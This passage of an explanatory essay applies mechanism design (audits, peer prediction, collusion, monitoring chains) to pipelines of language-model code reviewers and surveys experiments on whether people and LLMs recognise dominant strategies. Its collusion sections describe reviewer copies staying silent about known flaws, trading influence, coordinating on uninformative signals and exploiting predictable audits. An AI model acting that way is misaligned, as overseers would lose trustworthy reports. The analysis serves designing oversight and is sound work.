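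More sophisticated peer-prediction methods are designed to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. Gao and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this using only the reviewers' reports, without prior knowledge of how their signals are distributed. The reports alone don't show which signal the reviewers are reporting. When the useful signal takes effort to obtain, there are always settings in which every reviewer would rather coordinate on the one that takes no effort.

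Reports are then audited at a rate p. An audited report earns the reviewer 1 point if it matches the engineer's finding. To cancel the reward for agreeing by luck, the reviewer loses 1 point if its report on another patch matches the engineer's finding on an unrelated patch. If a report isn't audited, the reviewer receives either a constant score or a peer score.

Suppose half of all patches are flawed, half have more than 100 lines, and length is unrelated to flaws. Reading a patch takes a reviewer effort equivalent to 0.02 points and gives a signal that is right 70% of the time. Under an accurate audit, an honest report earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 points on average, and reporting the length earns nothing. If each patch is audited with probability p and unaudited patches earn a constant reward, reading is worthwhile when 0.2p is more than 0.02. Any audit rate above 10% is therefore enough to make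 reading worthwhile, whatever the other reviewers do.

Suppose unaudited reports receive a peer score of the same form. Two honest reviewers each score 0.58 − 0.5 = 0.08, while two that report the length each score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Audits must outweigh this difference for honesty to become the highest-scoring equilibrium.

| Reward for an unaudited report | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| A constant | 10% |
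| A peer score at a tenth of its full size | At least 26% |
| A peer score at full size | At least 71% |

Gao and colleagues prove that, with peer prediction, making honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward takes at least as many audits as making it a dominant strategy with a constant reward, even though dominance is the stronger guarantee. The proof covers every peer-prediction method they knew of that needs no knowledge of the signals, under mild conditions on the scoring. Peer scores reward reviewers for coordinating on anything, and the audits have to offset that incentive.

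This comparison assumes that the operator wants protection against the bad equilibrium. If both reviewers in the example already read patches honestly, the peer score keeps them honest with no audits at all, because either reviewer would lose 0.08 points and save only 0.02 by switching to length. In several experiments people reported honestly, but in another they coordinated on uninformative answers. Copies of one language model probably share many superficial impressions of a patch, so training could easily lead them to agree on something other than whether the patch is sound.

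A compromise is to audit some reviewers and score the rest against them. Gao and colleagues describe a 2015 scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. Trusted graders check the top layer, and peers score each lower layer. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, though students further down need more levels of belief about the others' rationality. In the payments pipeline, one audit already scores every reviewer that read the patch, so the scheme would save audits only if the reviewers read different patches.

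### What "dominantly truthful" assumes

Some peer-prediction methods promise more than an equilibrium. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, designed one that compares two reviewers over several similar tasks. For yes-or-no questions, four tasks are enough:

1. Both reviewers judge the same four patches, and the operator splits these into two pairs.
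2. A pair counts as 1 if the reviewers agree that one patch is flawed and the other sound. It counts as −1 if they disagree on both patches in opposite directions, and otherwise as 0.
3. Each reviewer earns the product of the two numbers.

Each number is the determinant of a two-by-two table of the reviewers' answers, and larger batches use the same formula. For honest reviewers that are right 70% of the time, the average payment is 0.0064 points. If reviewer 1 reverses one report in five at random, the average falls to 36% of that amount. Because the two numbers are multiplied, two negative numbers also give a positive payment, so the operator need not know whether the reviewers tend to agree or disagree. For the same reason, a reviewer that reverses every report earns as much as an honest one.

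Kong calls a mechanism dominantly truthful if honesty maximizes an agent's expected payment whatever strategies the others play. If the agent believes that at least one informative colleague is honest, honesty must also have a strictly higher expected payment than any other strategy except a consistent relabelling of the answers. If reviewer 2 always says "sound", every payment is zero and reviewer 1 has no incentive at all. A reviewer with no beliefs about its colleague can therefore be sure only that no other strategy has a higher expected payment than honesty.

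"Whatever strategies" also covers fewer strategies than it seems to. Kong assumes that each agent receives one signal per task, applies the same rule to every task and does not communicate. These assumptions exclude an agent that reports a patch's length. If reviewer 2 does so, reviewer 1 averages 0.25 points by doing the same and zero by being honest, so honesty is no longer dominant. Kong also assumes that agents get their signals without effort, and notes that if effort is needed, no mechanism of this kind can motivate an agent whose colleagues make none. Kong's follow-up, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), gives a wider family of such mechanisms for the same kind of setting.

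The payments can also rank reviewers by accuracy without any audits, but only if there are at least three informative reviewers whose errors are independent given the truth. Language models' errors are correlated, so the ranking would tend to favour a reviewer that misses the same problems as the others over one that catches them.

### When the designer does not know the agents' beliefs

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, asked whether a designer who is unsure what agents believe about one another should give up on belief-based mechanisms. Requiring a mechanism to work whatever the agents believe is equivalent to requiring an ex post equilibrium if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of types. It is equivalent to requiring dominant strategies if each agent's preferences also depend only on its own information. The first equivalence can fail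 if the designer would accept several outcomes or if payments between agents have to balance.

A designer who wants to maximize revenue might still gain by letting the outcome vary with beliefs. But Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, showed that an auctioneer who judges each auction by its worst case over all possible beliefs can do no better than the best dominant-strategy auction, provided the distribution of bidders' values meets a regularity condition. The argument also depends on unusual beliefs and can fail if the auctioneer knows that everyone shares a common prior.

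*Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors* (Pham and Yamashita, 2023) shows how little disagreement is enough to restore it. Suppose two bidders each value an object at $1 or $2, and their values match two thirds of the time. A second-price auction earns $1.33 on average. The seller can add a side bet that pays each bidder 33 cents if the rival bids $1 and costs them 67 cents if the rival bids $2. A bidder with the low value expects to break even on the bet. A bidder with the high value expects to lose 33 cents, which is all of their expected profit from the auction, so the seller's average revenue rises to $1.67.

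Now suppose some of the possible values in the bidders' prior differ from the seller's by a fraction of a cent, and that this fraction reveals the rival's value. A bidder who values the object at $2 becomes certain that the rival does too, expects to lose 67 cents on the bet and stays out. A bidder who values it at $1 expects the rival to value it at almost $2 and also stays out. Revenue drops to zero, while the second-price auction would still earn $1.33. Pham and Yamashita prove that if priors can differ at all, no auction guarantees more revenue than the best dominant-strategy auction. Similarly, two reviewers with nearly identical training could have very different expectations of each other after reading a particular patch.

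The defence extends beyond auctions. *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Chen and Li, 2018) gives a condition under which it holds for general choices with payments and private values. Zhou (2025) covers choices between two options without payments, such as accepting or rejecting a patch. In that setting, dominant-strategy voting rules, in particular generalized forms of majority voting, are optimal if the designer is unsure of the agents' beliefs.

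But a worst-case guarantee does not rule out another mechanism that does equally well in the worst case and better in others. *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019), a comment on Chung and Ely's defence, disputes it with an argument that involves side bets. An operator may also know more than Chung and Ely's auctioneer does. It can give both reviewers the same patches, measure how often one says "flawed" when the other does, and set the peer scores accordingly. But training on those scores can change the reviewers and make the measurements out of date.

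## Do simple incentives survive collusion and stages with aims of their own?

So far, each stage has chosen its report alone. Two stages might also deviate together, for example if both reviewers approve a patch they know is flawed. An ordinary dominant strategy does not protect against this. Suppose the reviewers work separately, and each earns 1 point for reporting a real flaw but loses 2 points whenever the other objects, perhaps because the operator penalizes both for a delayed release.

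| Payoffs (reviewer 1, reviewer 2) | Reviewer 2 reports the flaw | Reviewer 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 reports the flaw | −1, −1 | 1, −2 |
| Reviewer 1 stays silent | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Reporting is dominant for each reviewer, yet both do better if both stay silent. It is not obviously dominant, because reporting could earn −1 and silence could earn 0. Li proved that obvious dominance rules such cases out: in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group of agents can deviate so that every member strictly gains. The proof is short:

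1. Suppose a group deviates and every member ends up strictly better off than if the whole group had been honest.
2. One member was the first to depart from honesty. Until then the group had played honestly, so this member was at an earliest point of departure.
3. From that point, the worst outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best outcome of the deviation, whatever anyone else does. The first member to deviate therefore cannot have gained, which contradicts step 1.

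As shown earlier, reporting a certain flaw is obviously dominant under the audit reward, so the two reviewers cannot both earn more points by staying silent about it.

### Side deals

Li's theorem covers only moves inside the mechanism, so it doesn't rule out collusion through side payments. In a clock auction, suppose one bidder values the object at $10 and another at $8. If both are honest, the first wins at $8 and gains $2. If the first pays the second $3 to quit at the start, the first wins for almost nothing and gains about $7, so both are better off. The second bidder might also quit early for free, since it would lose anyway. The theorem excludes only deviations in which *every* member of the group strictly gains, so an agent can still help another when doing so makes no difference to itself.

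A supervisor who is indifferent to what he reports is a weak point in any hierarchy. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives the example of a supervisor who samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to an employer who cannot see the quality. Without side deals, the employer can tie the worker's pay to the report and pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie. But if the supervisor and worker can secretly pay each other, they will choose whichever report gets the most money out of the employer and split the gain. The report is then worthless, and the employer would do better not to hire a supervisor.

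These transfers are usually favours, such as workers not making trouble for their foreman, and long relationships help to enforce them. Tirole therefore expects organizations to rotate supervisors and use outside auditors. An operator could similarly pair solvers and reviewers at random. Tirole also notes that a supervisor remains useful if the employer can tie the supervisor's pay to an outcome that reflects quality, which an audit provides.

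The value of a deal between stages depends on how much one stage's report affects another's reward. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before it, and neighbours can bargain. A monitor that discovers wrongdoing will hide it unless the reward for reporting it is at least the penalty its neighbour would otherwise avoid, plus the monitor's own expected loss from a false accusation by the next monitor. If the neighbour would lose 10 points, and the monitor has a 5% chance of being falsely accused and losing 20, the reward must be at least 11. Harsher penalties for the solver therefore make a reviewer's silence more valuable.

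The audit reward avoids this problem because the solver's penalty depends on the engineer's finding, not on what reviewer 1 reports. Neither stage can change the other's points, so their total is highest when each maximizes its own. Lying lowers that total, so the two stages can't both gain from it, even if they transfer points between them.

Reviewer 1 could sell its remaining influence over the decision. Staying silent about a certain flaw lowers its average reward from 1 to −1. If the solver values acceptance at 5 points and only reviewer 1 can block it, any payment between 2 and 5 benefits both. If the operator requires both reviewers' approval, the solver has to pay at least 4 in total.

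Reviewers can also collude to save effort. Two blind reviewers might take turns reading and share the results. Both would report honestly, but the operator would get one reading of each item instead of two. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a related case, in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. They find that the employer can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

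### Monitoring the monitors

An operator cannot keep reviewers honest by endlessly adding monitors to watch them if investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and rewards have an upper limit. Strulovici proves that under these conditions, no monitor in an endless chain investigates truthfully in any equilibrium without collusion. To keep everyone honest, rewards would have to grow along the chain until they passed the limit.

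But that growth can be very slow. If an investigation costs 1 point and detects 90% of wrongdoing, and rewards cannot exceed 100 points, the proof requires growth of only about 0.1% per level, so rewards could take about 4,600 levels to rise from 1 to 100. In a three-stage pipeline, who comes last matters more. A final monitor that nobody checks does best by making accusations without investigating, so the monitor before it has no reason to investigate either, and so on back to the first. The payments pipeline avoids this only because it ends with an engineer the operator assumes is honest.

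*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) instead checks the monitor with questions whose answers the employer already knows. Ann, who owns a restaurant, pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the customers' bills every night. Sometimes she secretly takes money out, and she pays him only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. Planted patches work the same way.

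In Rahman's main example, an employer usually asks a worker, Friday, to work but sometimes secretly asks him to shirk. A monitor, Robinson, earns a reward only if his report matches what the employer asked Friday to do. Suppose the employer asks Friday to shirk 10% of the time, and Robinson loses 1 point whenever he finds out what Friday did.

| Robinson's strategy | Average reward | Average reward minus effort |
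|---|---|---|
| Monitor Friday and report honestly | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 |
| Always report "working" | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 1 |
| Always report "shirking" | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 |

These rewards are just large enough for Robinson to be willing to monitor, and slightly larger ones would make him prefer to. If Friday were instructed to shirk only 1% of the time, the reward for catching the shirking would have to rise from 10 points to 100.

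Rahman acknowledges that this contract does not prevent collusion. If Friday tells Robinson his instructions, neither has to make any effort. Planted patches have the same weakness if a stage that knows about them can communicate with the reviewers. A random audit avoids this weakness if the operator draws it after the last report, because there is no secret to pass on beforehand.

### Two reviewers with a common goal

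Copies of one model may already want the same thing, so they may not need a deal. Suppose both reviewers are certain that the patch is flawed, but each values its acceptance at 3 points. The operator accepts the patch only if neither objects. As before, the audit reward averages 1 point for reporting the flaw and −1 for silence.

| Average payoffs (reviewer 1, reviewer 2) | Reviewer 2 reports the flaw | Reviewer 2 stays silent |
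|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 reports the flaw | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Reviewer 1 stays silent | −1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Honesty is no longer dominant. Reviewer 1's best choice is to report the flaw if reviewer 2 will report it, but to stay silent if it thinks the chance of reviewer 2 staying silent is above two thirds. Because of the shared goal, reviewer 1's choice again depends on a belief about another stage, which the audit reward was meant to make unnecessary. Copies of a model also have good reason to expect each other to make the same choice. Li's theorem does not apply here, because it requires honesty to be obviously dominant.

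A larger reward can make honesty dominant again. Suppose a report gains or loses R points in an audit, the engineer audits a share α of patches, and reviewer 1 believes the patch is flawed with probability q. Reviewer 1 then earns 2αR(2q − 1) more points on average by being honest than by staying silent. This difference has to be at least as large as the value of the goal.

| Reviewer's confidence in the flaw | Points needed per audit, with 10% of patches audited | Points needed per audit, with 1% audited |
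|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 150 |
| 80% | 25 | 250 |
| 55% | 150 | 1,500 |

As with the agreement bonus in an earlier section, no fixed reward is enough at every level of confidence.

The same thing happens with stated probabilities. Suppose the operator accepts a patch if reviewer 1 puts the chance of a flaw below 10%, and multiplies the quadratic score by 10 to make up for auditing one patch in ten. A reviewer that believes the chance is 30% loses only about 0.2², or 0.04 points, by stating just under 10%. The multiplier would have to be 750 to outweigh a goal worth 3 points. Lies are hardest to deter for patches close to the threshold, where a wrong decision probably does the least harm.

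The operator doesn't need to know what the reviewers want if it knows how much they could gain. Rahman proves that when rewards and penalties are capped at z points, the employer can deter a deviation if the gain from it is at most z times the total change it causes in the probabilities of what the employer observes. Under the original audit reward, silence about a certain flaw moves 10% of the probability from "the audit confirms the report" to "the audit contradicts it". The total change is therefore 20%, which multiplied by 10 points gives the 2-point limit found earlier. Rahman also shows that one payment scheme can work for all preferences with gains below a known limit.

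But nobody can yet measure such a limit for a language model. Bergemann and colleagues' general mechanism also assumes that an agent's private gains are finite. If a model would give up any number of points for its goal, no reward is large enough to outweigh that goal.

### The reward an operator sets and the aims a model acquires

These calculations assume that a model weighs points against its other aims. Bergemann and colleagues point out that training can leave a model with preferences that are opaque even to its developers. They offer several ways to understand "preferences" in an AI system, including literally, as whatever training has reinforced, and as shorthand for consistent choices, whatever goes on inside the model. They cite evidence that GPT models' choices often pass economists' tests of consistency and that larger models choose more consistently, although the preferences that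 researchers measure can depend on the prompt.

The effect of a dominant incentive depends on where the reward acts. During training, it makes honest reports more common whether or not the model aims for points, as explained in the first section. But the scores do not determine which aim the model learns. A reviewer that aims to find flaws, one that aims to earn points and one that aims to get the engineer to agree with it could all give the same reports on every audited patch in training.

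These reviewers may differ once the operator deploys them with fixed weights. The one that wants to find flaws keeps looking for them. The one that wants points has a reason to be honest only if it believes that points still count and no other aim outweighs them. The incentive no longer gives a reviewer that doesn't care about points any reason to be honest, so its honesty depends on the habits and aims it acquired in training. Continued training on audited patches from the live pipeline would keep reinforcing honest reports, but the reviewer's aims would still be uncertain.

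### Believing in the audits

Even a model that cares only about points must believe that the audits are real, and no reward scheme can remove that need. Li, discussed earlier, showed which promises agents can check for themselves. In *Credible Mechanisms*, Akbarpour and Li (2018) ask whether the person running a mechanism would want to break a promise that nobody can check. They call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules, even though the auctioneer could deviate in any way that looks legitimate to each bidder separately.

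A sealed second-price auction isn't credible, because the auctioneer gains by inventing a rival bid just below the winner's. Akbarpour and Li study auctions that maximize revenue when only the winner pays and the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Such an auction can have any two, but not all three, of these properties: bidders act only once, they have dominant strategies, and the auction is credible. A first-price auction lacks dominant strategies, and an ascending auction takes many rounds.

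The audit reward avoids this conflict because no reviewer's reward depends on another's secret report. But the operator has a similar temptation. Once the reports are in, an operator that expects them to be honest would rather skip the audit and save the engineer's time. A reviewer cannot tell a skipped audit from chance, since nine in ten patches go unaudited anyway. Even with an honest operator, there is about a 1% chance that 44 patches in a row go unaudited.

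A public random draw, together with the engineer's published findings, would let reviewers detect a skipped audit. The operator also needs to keep auditing a random sample to estimate how many flaws the reviewers miss. But a model that remembers nothing from one patch to the next cannot observe the audit rate, so it has to rely on what the operator tells it or what it learned in training.

The reviewer must also believe that audits are unpredictable. With 10 points at stake per audit, reporting a flaw it is sure of is worth 20 points times the probability it assigns to an audit of that patch. Suppose the reviewer values acceptance at 1 point. If it expects every patch to have a 10% chance of an audit, honesty is worth 2 points, which is more than acceptance. If it thinks half of all patches have a 19% chance and the rest a 1% chance, honesty is worth 3.8 points on the first half and only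 0.2 on the second. The average audit rate is the same, but the reviewer is honest about only half the patches. Drawing the audits after the reports makes this belief false, but a model could still hold it.

Audits may become more important as other forms of oversight weaken. Based on its tests of models before release, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

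Bergemann and colleagues note that a model may be unsure whether it is in a test or in real use, and suggest that designers could use this uncertainty to discipline it. A reviewer that always suspects a test acts as if audits were more common, so its suspicion does not weaken the incentive. But suspicion does make test results harder to interpret. Honesty in an obvious evaluation shows how a reviewer behaves when it thinks a check is likely, not how it behaves at a 10% audit rate. Random audits of ordinary work measure this better, because the reviewer cannot tell which patches will be audited when it reports on them.

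## Do people and language models recognise a dominant strategy?

Under the audit reward, honest reporting is best for reviewer 1 whatever the other stages do. But a reviewer may not recognise this from a description of its reward. Economists have long tested whether people recognise dominant strategies, and researchers have recently run similar tests on language models. Almost all the evidence comes from auctions and procedures for sharing out goods.

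### Three pairs of games

Li tested obvious dominance in 2015 with 144 students at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four. He compared three pairs of games. Honest play is dominant in all six games but obviously dominant in only one game of each pair. Both games in a pair give the same result if everyone plays honestly. The instructions did not mention dominant strategies.

The first pair was the sealed second-price auction and the ascending clock auction. Participants knew what the prize was worth to them and played ten rounds. The second pair added a random surcharge of up to $3, which participants learned only after the auction. The highest bidder won only if they beat the next-highest bidder by more than the surcharge, and then paid that bidder's price plus the surcharge. Li included these unusual rules because people might do well in an ordinary clock auction simply from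 having seen one before.

In the third pair, four participants divided four cash prizes worth up to $1.25 each. In one version, everyone submitted a ranked list, and a computer went through the participants in a random order, giving each the highest prize on their list that was still available. In the other, they took turns picking a prize. In the list version, ranking the prizes by value is dominant but not obviously dominant, because someone who lists the second-best prize first might get it, while an honest list might bring only the third-best.

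| Game | Rounds | Error where honesty is only dominant | Error where honesty is obviously dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with surcharge | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Prizes | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The auction error is the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The prize error is the share of games that ended differently than they would have under honest play. The auction errors are large compared with the roughly $4 that the winner of an ordinary auction would gain on average if everyone bid honestly.

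Low stakes do not explain the mistakes. Li ran the prize games again with 404 participants, who each played once for prizes twelve times as large. The result still differed from what honest play would have produced in 40% of the games with lists and 8% of the games with turns. A wrong list cost the person who submitted it $2.30 on average.

### Which part of the clock helps?

In a clock auction, unlike a sealed auction, bidders decide live, watch the price rise, and see when rivals quit. Of these features, only live bidding makes honesty obviously dominant. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated the features in a 2022 experiment, which Zhang discusses. In one version, participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play out the auction, with their bids as automatic exit prices. This was still a sealed auction because nobody could act while the clock ran.

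This passive clock alone removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed auction and the full clock auction. Live bidding removed a further 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing bidders when their rivals quit accounted for almost 40%, although a rival's exit does not affect what the prize is worth to the bidder. These shares exclude the first three rounds. In the first round, people did better with live clocks than with any version of the sealed auction, so obvious dominance may help most before people have any experience.

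Zhang takes the result as evidence for the local comparisons described in an earlier section, because a rising price draws attention to the difference between one bid and the next. The passive clock may also have helped by giving people clearer feedback after each round. We cannot tell from Li's data alone whether obvious dominance caused the improvement, because his clock auction changed all of these features at once.

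### An obvious mechanism that did not help

*Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) found that obvious dominance brought no improvement. Two people divided 20 units of a good. Each had an ideal amount and lost a point for every unit their share was above or below it. The intended rule gives each person 10 units if both want less than 10 or both want more. Otherwise, the person whose demand causes the surplus or shortage has to adjust. For example, if the ideal amounts are 17 and 5, the shares are 15 and 5.

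In the direct version, both people stated their ideal amounts at the same time, and honesty was dominant but not obviously dominant. In the obvious version, both started with 10 units and said whether they wanted more or fewer. If they chose opposite directions, their shares moved one unit at a time until either stopped. A third version let one person report first and the other respond. A fourth matched the direct version, except that people could see each other's tentative reports and revise their own until time ran out.

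| Version | Games that reached the intended result |
|---|---|
| Direct reports | 48.7% |
| Obviously dominant steps | 43.8% |
| One person reports first | 53.9% |
| Direct reports with live feedback | 73.6% |

People did choose well at individual steps. In the obvious version, 67.8% of decisions were consistent with the dominant strategy, while only 35.3% of reports in the direct version were honest. But reaching the intended shares could take up to seven correct decisions, and either person could end the process for both. Someone who makes each decision correctly 90% of the time gets all seven right only 48% of the time. In the direct version, dishonest reports often did no harm. For example, if the ideal amounts were 3 and 4, any two reports of at most 10 gave the right shares.

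The same problem could affect the falling clock described earlier for eliciting a reviewer's belief. Suppose the clock starts at 100% and falls one percentage point at a time, and the reviewer has a 1% chance of stopping it by mistake at each step. A reviewer whose belief is 70% will then stop the clock too early about a quarter of the time. Reporting 70% directly avoids these extra chances of error.

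The version with live feedback succeeded largely because people could see what the other person was about to do and respond to it. In 87.5% of cases, their final report was a best reply to the other's. Relying on such responses is almost the opposite of a design in which nobody has to think about anyone else, and live feedback could make it easier for a chain of AI reviewers to coordinate on a wrong answer. The comparison also has weaknesses, since only 24 people took part in the feedback version, and Brown and colleagues ran the obvious version in 2021, almost four years after the others.

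### An obvious mechanism that did help

*Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026) found a clearer benefit. Five people each owned one of five objects arranged in a line, such as work shifts ordered by time of day. Each person had a favourite and, on either side of it, liked objects less the further away they were. The experiment compared top trading cycles, the procedure described earlier, with the *Crawler*, in which neighbours swap objects whenever each wants the other's.

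Participants either submitted a full ranking or made their choices gradually. In the gradual Crawler, a participant only had to decide whether to keep the current object or move towards the next one. Honesty was obviously dominant only in this version. All four versions would have led to the same allocation if everyone had been honest.

| Version | Share of the welfare from honest play | Honest first choices | Honest throughout |
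|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual Crawler | 93.3% | 94.2% | 62.6% |
| Crawler with rankings | 81.0% | 55.1% | 49.4% |
| Gradual top trading cycles | 80.5% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Top trading cycles with rankings | 86.3% | 69.3% | 66.1% |

Making the choices gradual lowered welfare under top trading cycles, and the Crawler's rule did not help on its own. Combining the two worked, apparently because each decision was small and safe. A mistake may also do less damage than in the rationing game, because when one person stops, the others can keep trading.

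Honest first choices are not fully comparable across the versions, because the gradual Crawler offered at most three options at the first step, while the rankings covered five objects. Chernulich and colleagues also ran only two sessions per version. When they allowed for similarities within sessions, the gradual Crawler's welfare advantage over top trading cycles with rankings was no longer statistically significant.

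### Votes and probability reports

People find it especially hard to work out what others must know in a hypothetical situation. In a 2014 voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa, cited by Li, participants who all voted at once often failed to consider what the other votes would reveal if their own vote were decisive. They were much better at using the same information when they could see the other votes first, so their difficulty was mainly in imagining the situation rather than interpreting the votes.

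This weakness can make people more honest than the theory predicts. In the earlier example of unanimous approval, a reviewer that overlooked what a decisive vote implies would object to a patch it believed to be flawed, as the operator wants. But an operator shouldn't rely on reviewers making this mistake, because a more capable model could work out that approval is the better vote if the others are honest.

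Explaining the incentives can make people's probability reports less truthful. In 2022, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a rule that converts a quadratic score into a chance of winning a prize. People who were told about the incentives misreported more than people who were not, and false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the prize chances that the rule offers, most did not pick the theoretically best option.

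The earlier table of quadratic scores suggests one reason. A reviewer that believes a flaw has a probability of 0.7 can state 0.5 and be certain of scoring 0.75, only 0.04 less than it would score on average by stating 0.7. Someone who looks at the two possible scores rather than their average may prefer to state 0.5. Telling a reviewer that an honest probability earns the most on average may therefore be better than giving it the whole table.

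### Four language models that make mistakes

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*. They chose four models that could follow the rules but still made enough errors for an improvement to show. All four are well behind current systems. Three copies of a model competed in each auction, each with a private value between $0 and $49. The clock did not reveal when rivals quit, so bidders learned nothing about one another except that the auction was still running.

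| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed auction | Average bid minus value, clock auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

People usually bid too much in sealed second-price auctions, but these models bid too little. Their explanations often cited keeping a profit margin, but bidding low for that reason makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. Suppose a bidder values the object at $34 and bids $30 to secure a $4 profit. If the highest rival bid is $32, the bidder loses, whereas a $34 bid would have won the object at a $2 profit. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

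Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed auction and changed only the accompanying text. The errors below are average distances between bid and value, so overbids and underbids do not cancel out. The starting figures differ slightly because the comparison groups differ.

| Added text | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lays out what happens if the bid wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
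| States that the bid decides whether the bidder wins, not the price | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Asks what the other bidders expect this bidder to do | $3.16 | $3.87 |

Asking the models to form beliefs about their opponents' behaviour raised the error by about $0.76, and the error rose for all four models. Asking about opponents' expectations had no statistically significant effect after a correction for the number of prompts tested. One prompt about beliefs did reduce the error, to $2.13. It stated that all bidders were rational and that everyone knew this, then asked whether there was a strategy they would all settle on. This wording points towards the answer rather than asking the model to predict what its rivals will do.

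These results come from only four models. The improvements from the first two texts are significant when tested alone, but they narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold after a correction for all twenty prompts in the experiment. The effects of both texts, and of the question about opponents' behaviour, are not significant in a stricter test that treats each model as a single observation.

A second task gives some support to the same pattern. The models played students who ranked four schools. Each school provisionally kept the applicant with the highest priority, and rejected students applied to the next school on their list. Ranking the schools honestly is a dominant strategy because a rejection never harms a student's chances at the next school. The models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. A short statement that a rejection only sends a student to the next school cut this to 0.2%.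 Asking the models to think one rejection ahead raised it to 7.8%, and asking what other students believed raised it to 9.1%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a version with an obviously dominant strategy, which asked yes-or-no questions about one school at a time. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors, Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions, and Claude made 16 in 194. These figures count wrong answers to single questions, not wrongly ordered pairs in a full ranking, so they do not show whether the questions reduced mistakes.

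### Better bids without better explanations

Each model wrote a short plan before bidding. When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it closely. But the plans did not show why the helpful texts worked. Errors fell by more than a third when models were told that the bid decides only whether the bidder wins, yet a keyword search found that point in none of 600 plans. When the text laid out the two outcomes, the share of plans that mentioned the second-price rule stayed almost unchanged, at about 33%.

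The request to consider worst cases raised the share of plans that discussed them from 2% to 43%, with no detectable improvement in the bids. In the clock auction, bidders quit near their values whether or not they stated the rule of staying in until the price reaches their value.

Keyword searches can miss points made in other words, but an AI judge using a broader definition still found an explanation of why honest bidding is safe in only 2.7% of these models' plans. The plans are also brief and may leave out much of what determines a bid. Even so, an operator who wants to know whether a reviewer understands its incentives should test its reports, not just ask it to explain the reward.

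### Stronger models

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeated the sealed auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' average error without any help was about $0.03, so the helpful texts could barely improve on it. Many of the models' plans contained a formal proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

These models could still misread the rules. One rewording defined a bidder's "price to win" as the highest bid by any other player. This describes a second-price auction correctly, but Claude Sonnet 5 often took it for a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids. It then worked out the equilibrium for that auction, which is to bid two thirds of one's value when there are three bidders. Its average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

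Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with people in earlier experiments. GPT-5 mini bid almost exactly as theory predicts when each bidder knew what the object was worth to it. The paper also covered auctions where the object is worth the same to everyone but bidders have only partial information about its value. The highest bidder has then probably overestimated the value and will overpay unless it allows for this, a mistake known as the *winner's curse*. In all five models, including GPT-5 mini, the curse was stronger in first-price than in second-price auctions, as it is in people. A model that can find a dominant strategy may therefore still do badly when it has to infer what others know.

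Presenting a sealed auction as a clock auction had mixed effects on language models. Shah and colleagues found that it improved the bids of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which already bid almost honestly. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a similar description helped Gemma considerably but made Gemini worse.

### From bids to reviews

None of these experiments tested a review pipeline. In an auction, the experimenter tells each bidder what the object is worth, so the bidder only has to decide what to bid. A reviewer first has to find out whether the patch has a flaw. This makes code review like the Sudoku puzzle mentioned earlier, where the solution is obviously dominant but still hard to find. Making the incentive easier to see may stop a reviewer from hiding a flaw, but it won't help the reviewer find one.

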